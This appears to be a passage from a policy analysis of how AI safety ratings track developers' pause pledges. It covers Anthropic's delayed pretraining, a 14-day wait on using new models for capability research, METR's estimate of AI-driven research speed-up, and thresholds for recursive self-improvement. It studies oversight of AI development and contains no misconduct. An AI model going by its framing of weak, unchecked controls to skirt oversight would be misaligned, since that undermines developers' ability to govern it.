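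On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, had been due to begin in November, but the company put it off until January, a wait of six weeks or more. It wants the extra time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller-scale research is continuing, and Anthropic will wait longer if it finds the improvements insufficient in January. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

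Neither company is reported to have acted because a model had reached a threshold for automated research. OpenAI was responding to an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted his company's delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards the laws he wants, not as the result of a rule in the company's safety framework.

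One of those steps concerns research automation. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a first brake on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The waiting period starts whenever the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, so unlike a pause pledge, it needs no capability threshold for automated research.

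No developer seems to have announced that a model has reached its threshold for automated research. If no model has, no developer has yet had to keep a pledge to pause at that point, so trackers can't check their scores against kept or broken pledges. A company could also have crossed its threshold without recognising it or saying so.

Developers may be close to some of these thresholds. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, summarises a report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. This is well below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold, but close to the doubling that Google DeepMind once gave as its example of substantial acceleration.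 The comparison with Google DeepMind's figure is loose, because the two figures use different baselines and METR was studying another company. Still, if Google DeepMind had kept the number, an outsider could have asked whether its own research had sped up that much.

### How far the pauses support the ratings

The two companies that held back training also had the highest overall scores in July, as one would hope if the grades were valid. But they also train some of the most capable models, so they were likely to meet serious problems before lower-ranked companies did. Two companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

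OpenAI's and Anthropic's written pledges were a poor guide to what they did. OpenAI promises to halt at its Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it paused for a different reason. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, but in November it delayed a training run without requiring anyone else to do the same. Its new policy commits it to delay when it has a significant lead, which it may have believed it had. Even so, a reader who had seen only the change in wording would probably have expected Anthropic to do less than it did.

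How much it did is hard to establish. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November. The blog also found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It accepts that something probably was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than most of what the trackers read.

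An incident is also an easier reason to stop than a test result. If hackers broke into Tarn and copied its model, everyone at the company would know something was wrong, and the engineers would know roughly what to fix. When Tarn's model completes 23 tasks in June, nothing bad has happened. The agents are working well, the staff like them, and repairing the security flaw may take months. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop training, despite the setback, when its safeguards have visibly failed, but it is much weaker evidence that one would stop because of a test result.

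### Strong promises and modest ones

SaferAI prefers "will" to "may" in companies' pledges, which helps outsiders know what to expect. But rewarding firm wording doesn't measure how likely a company is to keep its pledges, and the firmest ones are often the hardest to keep. A company that promises only what it is sure it can deliver may deserve more trust but get a lower score.

Suppose Tarn could promise either to halt all training for six months if a model completes 20 of the company's research tasks, or to wait 14 days before using any new model in its research. If its managers would keep the 14-day promise nine times out of ten, it would produce an expected delay of 12.6 days (0.9 × 14) when a model completes 20 tasks. The six-month promise would produce a longer expected delay as long as the chance of keeping it is above 7% (12.6 ÷ 180). So a strong promise can be better even if the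 company is quite unlikely to keep it, unless breaking it would also damage trust in everything else the company says.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example of a modest promise. It is short and specific and applies to every new frontier model, so Anthropic could build a record of keeping it fairly quickly. SaferAI would give the wait no credit unless Anthropic added it to its safety framework, because SaferAI scores only what is in the framework. The wait also has a weakness that the scores would not reveal. As Tech Trenches complains, Amodei's essay does not say that anybody checks the wait or publishes a record of how staff used the new model. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

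A good reply to the case for modest promises is that a firm promise has some value even if the company later abandons it, because the company has to do so in public. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on risk gives outsiders a reference point for seeing when a company lowers its standards, and a firm pause pledge does the same. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was firm enough for everyone to recognise the change in 2026, and the company published a long explanation of its reasons. Google DeepMind's last sentence on pausing promised so little that the company could remove it without explanation.

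That only works if somebody compares the old text with the new and the company faces some consequence for the changes. The comparison often comes late, as it did with Google DeepMind. The changes have so far had almost no effect on ratings, though critical comments and press coverage may do a company some harm. Trackers could mark down any company that withdraws a pledge, but this would penalise Anthropic and Meta while sparing companies that never made one, so the safest way to avoid the penalty would be to promise nothing.

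Wang and colleagues suggest a way to give credit for promises of either kind. Each commitment would state exactly what counts as fulfilling it, and companies would later report what they did for each one, for instance after six months. A tracker could then score the reports as well as the promises. Because companies would be describing their own conduct, someone independent would have to check the reports. For a pause pledge that has never been triggered, a company could report little more than whether the tests had run on schedule and what they had found.

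The Future of Life Institute concluded in July that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this on its finding that what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said about safety did not match their commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

### Have ratings changed what companies publish?

Even a rating that poorly predicts whether companies keep their pledges could do some good if companies responded to it. The clearest sign of a response is the AI Safety Index's survey, which companies answered only because the institute asked. Some answers contain details the companies had not published elsewhere, such as Z.ai's account of how it monitors internal use of its models.

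Cumming announced in December 2025 that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with sharing details of their whistleblowing policies, and said Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon. It also advised Meta to complete the survey, which Meta had done by July.

xAI stopped answering over the same period, so the number of participants stayed at five while the Index grew from eight companies to nine. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that companies had shown little or no interest in it at first. He chairs the institute that runs the survey, and the article quotes no company that confirms what he said.

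It is harder to show that a rating has changed the text of a framework, though Meta is again the best candidate. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear who at Meta made decisions about safety, and asked for clearer authority. The framework that Meta published in April 2026 names two decision-makers, but it also removes the company's promise to stop. Meta may have named them in response to the advice, but new laws were pushing companies in the same direction, and the institute mentions approaching American and European deadlines when it describes the longer frameworks of 2026.

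The advice on thresholds, which matter more for a pause, seems to have achieved little. The institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for more measurable thresholds in December and again in July.

Ratings may have more effect on campaigners than on companies. Wang and colleagues describe research on an older scorecard from Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. The researcher read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people at companies and civil society groups. She found that the scorecard had helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information that they could use in different ways. If AI ratings work similarly, the most useful result of the July edition may have been the headline about companies retreating from their pledges, even though the grades barely reflected it.

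Anthropic has not restored its old pledge. More than four months after the institute urged the company to do so, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade it.
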